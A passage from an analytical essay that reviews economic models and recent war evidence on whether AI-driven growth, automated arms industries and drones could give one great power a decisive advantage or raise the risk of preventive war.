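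Optimists mostly accept this logic but dispute the timing. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a formal model on the optimists' side, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

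Weak links are less reassuring for the balance of power than for forecasts of the distant future. Output in the ten-task economy eventually levels off, but a country that reached that plateau in ten years would grow by 26 percent a year on the way, and knowing that the growth must end would do little to reassure a rival. If the climb took forty years, growth would average only 6 percent a year. The case against a dangerous shift in power therefore depends mainly on automation being slow. History supports that assumption, although past machines could each do only a few tasks and the AI in question could do nearly all of them.

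### A model of two economies

Fast growth upsets the balance only if some economies grow faster than others. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma examines when one side's early lead would widen and when it would fade. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance, and he distinguishes such a lead from the power to coerce. His model assumes AGI that can replace people in any task, so it leaves out weak links.

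It follows four gaps between leader and follower: in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely their economies use it (z), in the hardware that runs it (h), and in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the first three change each year like this:

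change in x = λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z exceeds h

change in h = μ·(income gap) + λh·h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader, and at −0.2 it halves in about three and a half years. The other letters describe how one gap affects another: β is how much a country's AI improves through use, ρ is how much adoption rises when AI improves, μ is how much extra hardware a richer country builds, and τ is how much a hardware shortage slows deployment. The income gap depends on x, z and ordinary capital. Capital can respond to higher productivity at once or gradually, which affects how soon incomes diverge more than whether they do.

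**The deployment flywheel.** Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both λx and λz are −0.2. A deployment gap of z generates enough learning to sustain a quality gap of βz/0.2. A quality gap of x generates enough adoption to sustain a deployment gap of ρx/0.2. One trip around this loop therefore multiplies the original gap by βρ/0.04. If the result is greater than 1, the lead grows, and in general it grows when

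βρ > λx·λz.

With β and ρ both at 0.1, each trip multiplies the gap by 0.25, so the lead fades. With both at 0.3, each trip multiplies the gap by 2.25, so the lead grows even though AI is not improving itself and the follower is constantly copying.

The result is very sensitive to these coefficients. If the leader starts with an income 10 percent higher than the follower's, after 20 years it will be about twice as rich as the follower if β and ρ are both 0.3, and about 180 times as rich if both are 0.4. The difference is this large because the logarithm of the ratio of their incomes grows exponentially, so the ratio itself grows faster than exponentially. Nobody has measured either coefficient for AGI, and Sytsma lets each take any value from 0 to 1.

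**The hardware-reinvestment loop.** If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the flywheel stalls. The leader can still get further ahead by spending part of its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more from running it, and earn more. When capital adjusts quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if

βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

Sytsma's range for μ is 0.003 to 0.1, which he equates with spending 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to what the world spent on cloud services in 2025, and the high end would amount to a wartime mobilization. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 0.3, the loop requires μ to exceed 0.08, or about 8 percent of GDP. Even with β at its maximum of 1, it requires more than 3 percent. The loop is also slow. With μ at 0.1 and β at 0.3, a 10 percent lead would take more than 20 years to double.

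### What 4,000 simulations found

Since so many of the numbers are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 20 percent of the runs the two economies were converging, and the length of the head start made almost no difference to this share. It did affect how extreme the outcome became. With fast-adjusting capital, the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years rose from 46 percent with the shortest head start to 62 percent with the longest. (Starting from parity, a 100-fold gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades.)

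In all, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap. An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of them, the hardware loop drove 80, and the deployment flywheel drove 2. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because expanding deployment soon uses up the available hardware, and further growth then depends on reinvestment. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer.

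Only 4 percent of the extreme cases occurred without an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't show that economic dominance without one is unlikely, because the share depends on how many runs included an explosion to begin with. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 and counted every positive value as an explosion. That range implies that about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs had none, and 82 of those, or about 5 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. If he had stopped at 0.20 instead of 0.50, about 2,400 runs would have lacked an explosion. The shares reflect the ranges he chose and should not be read as probabilities.

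The upper limit of 0.50 rests on four guesses: that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of the progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Other work gives reasons to doubt that the feedback from AI improving AI would last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, computing power and data as inputs that could run short and weaken it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that AI research can sustain exponential progress only if it keeps making AI cheaper to run as well as more capable. Otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

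On the other hand, "intelligence explosion" is a broad label for every λx above zero. At a λx of 0.05, a lead in AI quality grows by only 5 percent a year. Ordinary AI-assisted research might achieve that with people still in charge and without leading to superintelligence. Some of the 1,942 runs may therefore also describe AI short of superintelligence.

A hundredfold gap is also far more than a war would require. A country with twice its rival's income can outspend it two to one on ships and missiles while spending the same share of its income. Sytsma doesn't report how many runs reached a twofold or fivefold gap, but two of his footnotes give some indication. Lowering the threshold for an extreme outcome from 100-fold to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that meet it. Among the runs that were diverging but fell short of 100-fold, the leader's income was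 on average only 30 percent higher after 20 years. So the model mostly produces either a moderate lead or an implausibly large one. That is partly an artifact of its equations, in which catching up gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did get easier, fewer leads would grow, and runaway gaps would level off at a very large but finite size.

The assumption of perfect substitution also makes the model more likely to predict divergence. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes it and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, because human labor no longer limits the leader once AI does most of the work. His argument holds if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, as in the weak-link models, a country instead gains less from adding AI the more it already uses. Sytsma doesn't pursue that case in the appendix, though Jones and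 Tonetti build their argument on it.

### Acting before it is too late

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt. He took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and changed the parameters to represent a policy, starting when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced computing with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of third countries through technical standards and procurement rules.

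Denial worked well in runs without an explosion. At medium strength it kept the gap below 100-fold in 67.5 percent of them, and at full strength in 92.8 percent. With an explosion under way, those figures fell to 6.2 and 11.5 percent. Containment achieved little, preventing at most 19 percent of the extreme outcomes without an explosion and fewer than 1 percent with one. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial applied near the start prevented about a quarter of the explosion cases.

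These numbers apply only if the follower can carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would have trouble restricting that rival's chips unless it controlled some essential mineral or machine. Without that control, it might turn to sabotage or bombing, which could slow the same loops. Sytsma's finding about timing would then become a reason for preventive attack, because the follower's best chance comes while the gap is small. That is also when the follower knows least about whether the gap will grow.

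### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an even larger lead, in which one country comes to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson describes the conclusions as lightly held and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent such a lead.

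His argument assumes that an economy grows faster as it gets bigger. In his simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, so its growth rate is k times its current size. If k = 0.001, an economy of size 100 starts out growing at 10 percent a year and one of size 50 at 5 percent. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and eleven times after nine. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at two. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year ten, so it can only describe a limited period.

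Countries that trade freely share in each other's growth, so the competition is between trading blocs rather than individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore argues that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can cut off the rest and still outgrow them.

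Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, because eight times the current American share of a quarter would exceed total world output. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73 percent of world output. Britain's rise took generations, though, and other countries then industrialized too. An alliance would not need such a rise to produce most of the world's output, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

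Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines every country's output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. The leader might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year. It might also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology would diffuse to other countries. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies in the leading country would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German workers might use American AI to build robots in German plants, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, a government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable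 sales. He thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion, most plausibly by an American-led bloc that extended today's chip export controls.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has long argued that small leads in AI could become decisive, thinks diffusion would be much weaker than this because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals would need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. People would also have fewer secrets for spies to steal once AI did the research. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that countries learn more from products on sale and published results than from theft.

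They turned out to be imagining different scenarios. Kokotajlo assumed a leader with superintelligence and rivals without it, and Davidson agreed that in that case reverse engineering might well be too slow for rivals six months behind. But Davidson expected the burst of AI progress to end eventually, which would let others get equally good AI while much of the physical economy was still left to build. He also argued that the leader would need firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and that these firms could demand a large share of the gains. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find ways around them.

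Without superintelligence, Davidson's argument in this exchange looks stronger. If each country's AI is roughly as good as a human engineer, the follower can put its own AI engineers to work on copying, and ASML keeps its bargaining power. A lead could still last, but the leader would have to protect it by refusing to sell. Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts that a state becomes more willing to fight when it expects others to cut it off, so refusing to sell, the policy most likely to make the lead permanent, would also give the follower a stronger motive for war. A leader that kept trading would provoke less fear but would probably see its lead shrink.

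### How a delay becomes a gap

A lead can widen even if the follower copies everything, as long as copying takes time. A Coefficient Giving essay compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch. The second rider may stay thirty seconds behind, but the distance between them grows as both speed up. Similarly, a follower that adopts every technology D years late has an economy as large as the leader's was D years ago. The essay considers poor countries with a ten-year lag and finds that their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been with immediate adoption. The table applies the same arithmetic to shorter lags, assuming steady growth and two economies that would otherwise be equal.

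| Growth per year | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.3 |
| 18 percent | 1.18 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 30 percent | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.8 |

The entries show how many times larger the leader's economy becomes. At today's growth rates, a great power can adopt a technology three years late without much harm, but at 30 percent growth the same delay would leave it with less than half of its rival's output.

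In Coefficient Giving's model, firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If the cost of using machines halves every three years, a country where conditions for automation are ten times less favorable will automate about ten years later. Most of that disadvantage comes from low wages, expensive credit and unreliable electricity. These hold back Mali far more than China, which the essay counts as a leading economy. But policy can also put a great power at a disadvantage. By the same formula, export controls that doubled a country's cost of automation would set it back three years, and at 18 percent growth its rival's economy would become 1.6 times as large as its own.

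A gap that comes only from delay may not last. If the AI boost fades and the leader's growth slows, the follower keeps growing fast for a few more years and catches up. A government that expects its rival's lead to be temporary has a reason to wait rather than start a war, but it would have to believe this while the lead was still widening.

### From output to the odds of war

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 15 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent. Fifteen percent is a little above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario for 2040 and a little below the rate Coefficient Giving uses for full automation. The faster-growing economy is 1.7 times as large as the other after five years and 3 times as large after ten. If both spend the same share of output on defense, their military budgets diverge just as fast.

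If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined resources, which is a very crude assumption, the slower economy's chance falls from 50 percent to 37 percent after five years and 25 percent after ten. The drop in the first year is slightly less than three percentage points. With the numbers used earlier for Fearon's condition for preventive war (a war cost of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9), the faster economy could keep the peace that year by conceding about 55 percent of whatever they dispute. So a threefold lead could open within a decade without making preventive war worthwhile. The faster economy's growth would have to reach about 41 percent before the slower one's first-year loss became too large to offset with concessions.

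This reassuring result depends on how heavily the declining state weights future benefits. If it weights next year's benefits at 97 percent of this year's, the faster economy would have to concede 119 percent of the prize in the first year. That is impossible, so the declining state prefers to fight. Governments that think in decades, as China's is often said to, would be harder to satisfy with concessions.

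The assumption about odds could be wrong in either direction. Countries build up their armed forces over decades, so a few years of faster growth would at first add little to an existing fleet or missile stockpile, and the odds would shift more slowly than output. They would shift faster than output if the new economy could produce weapons that made the old stockpiles obsolete.

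## Automated industry and conventional military strength

Tripling a country's economy would not automatically triple its military strength, because the country would still have to turn its output into weapons that could win the wars it might fight. Automation could help it produce those weapons much faster, since machines that build cars and excavators without people could also build missiles and drones. It is harder to judge whether the weapons would win a war, although the recent fighting in Ukraine and Iran offers some evidence.

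### Robots that build robots

Governments that want more weapons quickly tend to run short of skilled workers. If robots did all the factory work, including making more robots and factories, output could keep doubling until some other input ran short. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, divides this process into three stages.

At first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They attribute a factor of two to bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, three to better-run firms, and two to office workers moving into manual jobs. Next, robots take over the physical work, and their factories together make everything needed to build more factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which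 microscopic machines might double in number within days or weeks. This stage is very speculative, and AI that is only as capable as human engineers probably couldn't reach it.

The robot factories matter most for the balance of power. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year (though in one passage of their appendix they say every few years). The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One of their two calculations starts from the fact that American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their plant and equipment. If manufacturers invested all of it in new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because "superhumanly smart" AI might run factories two to four times as productively. Without superintelligence, two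 years is the safer estimate from this calculation.

The other calculation assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, working day and night at the pace of an unusually good laborer. It would pay for itself in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers shorten it to about one year.

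*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar answer without assuming superintelligence or any new technology. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

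These rates apply to an economy that has already automated, and growth would be slower during the transition. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double during this period, partly because machine tools (the machines that shape parts for other machines) are scarce at first. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Minerals are a weaker constraint because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so growth would hardly slow even if ore became much more expensive. Cheap oil would run out, though, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy, not raw materials, to set the eventual limit. But even if the world has plenty of minerals, a country may not be able to buy them from a rival that fears its arms industry.

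*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world could make if they suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. It assumes that human managers run the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Drones are easier to produce because manufacturers can start in workshops and need fewer specialized parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 16 million drones in 2025 and consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030.

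By one estimate, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If China and the United States began automating on the same day, China's first new plants might open more than a year before America's. American firms could reduce that gap by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

### Overtaking a larger rival

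If an arms industry produces one tenth as much as its rival's, and its output doubles every year while the rival's stays constant, it catches up in about 3.3 years, since 3.3 doublings multiply output by about ten. After about 6.6 years, it produces ten times as much as the rival. These times change a great deal if the doubling is slower or the rival responds.

| Smaller industry's output | Larger rival's output | Years to draw level | Years to reach ten times the rival |
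|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Stands still | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Doubles every 2 years | Stands still | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Doubles every 33 months | Stands still | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Doubles every year | Grows 70 percent a year | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year, starting 2 years later | Never | Never |

According to Denain and Rivière, world drone production doubled every 33 months between 2022 and 2025, and American and European artillery shell output grew by about 70 percent a year after Russia invaded Ukraine.

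In the last row, the larger country responds after two years and maintains two and a half times the challenger's output as long as both keep doubling. If the two had started equal, the same delay would have left the late starter with a quarter of the leader's output, which is why Binder writes that a two-year head start means four times the production. The outcome therefore depends more on how soon the other side begins than on the exact doubling time.

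Growth might also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper with production experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, the challenger in the first row would match its rival's output after 3.2 years and produce ten times as much as its rival after 4.7 years.

However, overtaking a rival's arsenal takes longer than overtaking its annual production. If each side begins with the weapons it made over the previous twenty years, the challenger in the first row needs about 7.5 years, not 3.3, to build the larger arsenal.

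This difference matters a great deal for preventive war. If two countries start out equal and one doubles its arms output in a year while the other's output stays the same, the second country's share of their combined production falls from 50 to 33 percent. If its chance of winning a war also fell by 17 percentage points, the loss would be about twice what the rising state could offset with concessions in the earlier example of Fearon's model. But if its chance of winning followed its share of their combined stockpiles, it would fall by only half a percentage point that year, unless the new weapons made the old ones obsolete.

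Output of a single type of weapon has doubled yearly before. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, with human workers, when the government redirected much of the economy to war production. Unlike that wartime expansion, an automated industry could keep growing after all the civilian factories had been converted. But the wartime record also suggests that a large industrial power would respond if a rival began to overtake it.

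### Numbers, deception and command

A larger output of weapons helps only if numbers can beat quality. Burdette et al. (2026) at RAND examine this question in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, along with three other competitions: hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and attack versus defense in cyberspace.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND researchers' main example, in which 950 cheap robotic aircraft fight 300 better ones, each nine times as lethal. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper one has 950², or 902,500. If they fight to the end, the cheaper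 force wins with about 300 aircraft left. The nine-to-one ratio is roughly the advantage that Germany's first jet fighter had over the American Mustang, and the researchers doubt that either side could gain a much larger advantage against a sophisticated enemy.

They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Without pilots to train or keep alive, an air force could store such aircraft for years, as it stores missiles, which suits a country with automated factories. But the square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at the enemy. If crowded airspace, damaged runways or poor communications let only a few fight at a time, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and the 300 better aircraft win easily.

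AI can improve targeting by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can, but also help the other side hide. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) proposed that deception could be "AI's killer app". The RAND researchers imagine software that directs decoys, fakes radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog reports their point that combining sensor data is NP-hard, meaning no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But an approximate answer may be good enough to hit a tank, so this supports their case less than it seems to. Their simpler point, that no AI can analyze information it doesn't have, is more convincing.

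The same limit applies to command. The RAND researchers expect commanders to keep setting goals while local units decide how to reach them, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not. This would hold even though faster planning might seem to favor having one AI general direct everything. In cyber operations, attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. Binder reports that the American government put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, because of its hacking ability. The RAND researchers think AI could help defenders more in the longer run by finding flaws before anyone uses the software, although the AI that guards a network would itself become a target.

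Weapons design could also speed up. Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that Ukrainian drone makers already release new versions within weeks. AI engineers might develop missiles and aircraft at a similar pace, but somebody still has to build and test the prototypes. Davidson and Hadshar expect some kinds of research to accelerate only after automated industry has supplied the equipment for experiments.

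Replacing soldiers with machines would reduce military deaths, one of the main costs of fighting. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the rising state could offset a fall of nearly eight percentage points in its rival's chance of winning, but only about six if the cost of war dropped from 0.2 to 0.05. Robotic armies would therefore make preventive war somewhat easier to choose, even if they did not change the balance of power. The effect would be small in a war that also ruined cities or trade.

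### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Ferguson writes that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and that Chinese manufacturers will make 8 to 15 million this year. In a December 2025 plan, the Pentagon aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. The American target is far smaller, but these numbers are a poor measure of strength because they count small quadcopters together with long-range attack drones, and the Chinese figure seems to consist largely of commercial models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so parties will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power. This disagreement is the information problem in Fearon's theory, and it could cause a war even if neither side was ahead.

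Claims about battlefield results need even more caution. Ferguson repeats Ukrainian figures of more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and nearly 180,000 targets hit in May 2026. He also writes that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. The strike totals come from a government at war, which has a strong incentive to report success.

Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, is a little better documented. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, cites open-source trackers that documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. The 77.7 percent hit rate is Russia's own claim, but the economic argument hardly depends on it. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often attacks guns, radars or air-defense launchers worth millions. If only one in ten hit, each hit would cost about $325,000, roughly a tenth of the value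 of a $3 million target. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that such exchange ratios are especially dangerous for the United States because it has invested heavily in carriers and advanced aircraft.

Most of this evidence concerns cheap drones, and it is hard to say how much AI adds. NDU Press (2026) describes one reported use of AI in Ukraine. A pilot flies a drone toward its target and, before it enters the area where Russia jams radio signals, hands control to software that locks onto the target in the camera image. This gets around jamming, an effective countermeasure, though more expensive weapons have used the technique since the 1970s. Ruzic reports that Bumblebee drones, which steer themselves in the final attack, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. This shows that they work well enough for soldiers to keep using them, but not whether they perform better than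 drones that people steer.

These examples fit Daniels's judgment in *The "AI RMA"* (revolution in military affairs) that in the near term AI is more likely to complete an existing revolution than to start a new one. The existing revolution, which began before modern AI, uses advanced sensors to find targets and precise weapons to hit them. AI makes this cheaper and spreads it to more units.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a better test of whether superior technology produces victory. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in the 39-day conflict. According to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), AI tools helped them combine intelligence, prioritize targets and plan attacks. Nobody has published a comparison showing how many of those strikes they could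 have carried out without AI. Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. When the Foreign Affairs article was published in late June, the Iranian government remained in power and still had a stranglehold on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives.

Ferguson calls it "flatly wrong" to conclude that drone warfare favors small countries, and blames the result of the war with Iran on American forces' failure to modernize. He argues that the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets, and possibly kept the strait open, by using tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day. This is possible, but it is conjecture because no country has fought that way. Neither war has pitted a great power with fully modernized forces against another great power.

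### Attack, defense and occupation

On land, AI and drones now seem to favor the defender. Ferguson describes a zone about 20 miles wide along Ukraine's front in which people often survive for only minutes. Attackers have to cross that zone, while defenders can stay hidden. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* reports that the military analyst Michael O'Hanlon thinks drones have "revolutionized the close fight" by making it almost impossible to move unseen. But both are describing a long, static front. The Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, farther than most of the small drones on that front could fly. Larger drones and missiles could help Taiwan sink an invasion fleet, but they could also help China blockade the island.

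Over long distances, attackers have gained more. Ukrainian drones can hit refineries and other targets up to 1,000 miles away, Ferguson writes, and Iranian attacks damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars. So each side can hurt the other more easily than it can seize the other's territory. This makes conquest less attractive but doesn't necessarily make a crisis safer. If cheap weapons can destroy airfields, radars and ships in port, the side that shoots first may gain a lot, even when neither side could win a ground offensive.

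The defender's advantage may not survive a large difference in production. Suppose that cover and prepared positions make each defending drone nine times as effective as an attacking one. By the square law, the attacker needs three times as many drones to make the fight even. A country with ten times its rival's output would have far more than that, if it could bring enough of them to the same place. An industrial lead could also strengthen the defense. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, Aschenbrenner's robot factories make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. (Whether such defenses could stop a nuclear attack is a separate question.)

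Production alone would probably not be enough. Opponents adapt, and Russian engineers can modify the Lancet drone within weeks of finding a weakness, according to Ruzic. Armed forces can also be slow to buy what industry could make. Ruzic writes that Western defense programs usually take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment. An industry that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in seven years, so a government that took that long to deploy weapons would waste much of its lead. War can shorten the delay, and British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. Earlier promises also justify some skepticism. "Network-centric warfare" was supposed to give commanders an unprecedented view of the battlefield but failed to do so, according to War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*.

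Taking territory is harder than destroying what defends it. An occupier has to search buildings, guard roads and get some cooperation from the people who live there, and none of the evidence from Ukraine or Iran shows machines doing this. Robots that could do all human physical work might eventually manage the searching and guarding. Binder expects automated states to need fewer and fewer soldiers, which would remove a traditional limit on conquest by countries with small populations. But an occupier that could replace its soldiers with machines would still face sabotage, and perhaps robots supplied by the defeated country's allies.

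### What a decisive advantage would take

A conventional advantage is decisive only if it lets a state take or hold whatever it disputes with another great power, with losses it would accept, and keep it after the rival adapts. Destroying more targets than the enemy does isn't enough. The United States did that against Iran, a much weaker country, and still failed to get what it wanted.

By this standard, no great power is close to a decisive advantage over another through AI. China's lead in making drones probably comes closest. Ferguson considers China the most obvious beneficiary of the new kind of warfare, but notes that it has not fought a war since 1979 and so lacks the combat data that the best military AI depends on. The United States has more of that data and a partner, Ukraine, with far more experience of drones. A large economy can also correct a shortage of drones within a few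 years if it decides to.

Automated industry could change this judgment without superintelligence. If two countries started with equal arms output, and one doubled its output every year while the other waited four years to respond, the leader would be producing sixteen times as much as its rival. That ratio might overcome the defender's advantage and several rounds of countermeasures. But the rival would have to ignore years of visible construction of power stations and factories. It would also have to remain without automated industry of its own. According to Forethought's argument about diffusion, that is unlikely if the leader's companies sell their AI abroad.

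A local advantage is easier to get. A country trying to blockade an island or sink an invasion fleet needs superiority in one place for weeks or months, and a lead in a few kinds of drone, missile or sensor might provide it. Such a lead could appear with little warning, because software updates and new guidance systems are much harder to see from abroad than factories. On current evidence, the best-supported danger is therefore a war over limited aims, started by a side that believes, perhaps wrongly, that it has a brief advantage or is about to lose one.

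## Whether AI-enabled conventional forces could threaten nuclear deterrents

A nuclear-armed country that lost a limited war could still expect its nuclear weapons to protect its territory and government. This protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. That capability is why North Korea, Fearon's example, can resist far richer adversaries. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani for Foreign Affairs in 2025, told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have an economic advantage of about a thousand to one over the North.

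If forces equipped with sub-superintelligent AI could destroy a country's nuclear weapons, or stop them from reaching their targets, a conventional lead would threaten that country's survival. Subnuclear dominance would then become a strategic monopoly. This capability would also remove Fearon's main reason for doubting that nuclear powers would fight preventive wars, which is that the attacker would lose too much and conquer too little.

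*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was already weakening this protection. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities.) Countries protect their weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them on submarines and trucks. More accurate weapons threaten the silos, and better sensors threaten whatever is hidden. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) adds AI to these trends. Press thinks no single trend would transform the situation, but together they might.

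### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones make very little noise compared with the ocean. Submarines are so difficult to detect that they have occasionally collided.

AI could help find missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and by steering underwater drones. But American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). If the area is 40 million square kilometers and each sensor can detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometers away, covering it would take about 500,000 sensors. If each sensor raised one false alarm a month, somebody would have to check about 17,000 alarms a day. Software that doubled the detection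 range would reduce the number of sensors to about 130,000.

Stefanick doubts that software can keep improving the range this much. A more sensitive detector produces more false alarms, and signal processing can't fully compensate for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) models underwater sound and finds that warming water is shrinking detection ranges in most areas. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviews the technologies that supposedly threaten submarines and finds that only AI analysis of passive sonar can improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

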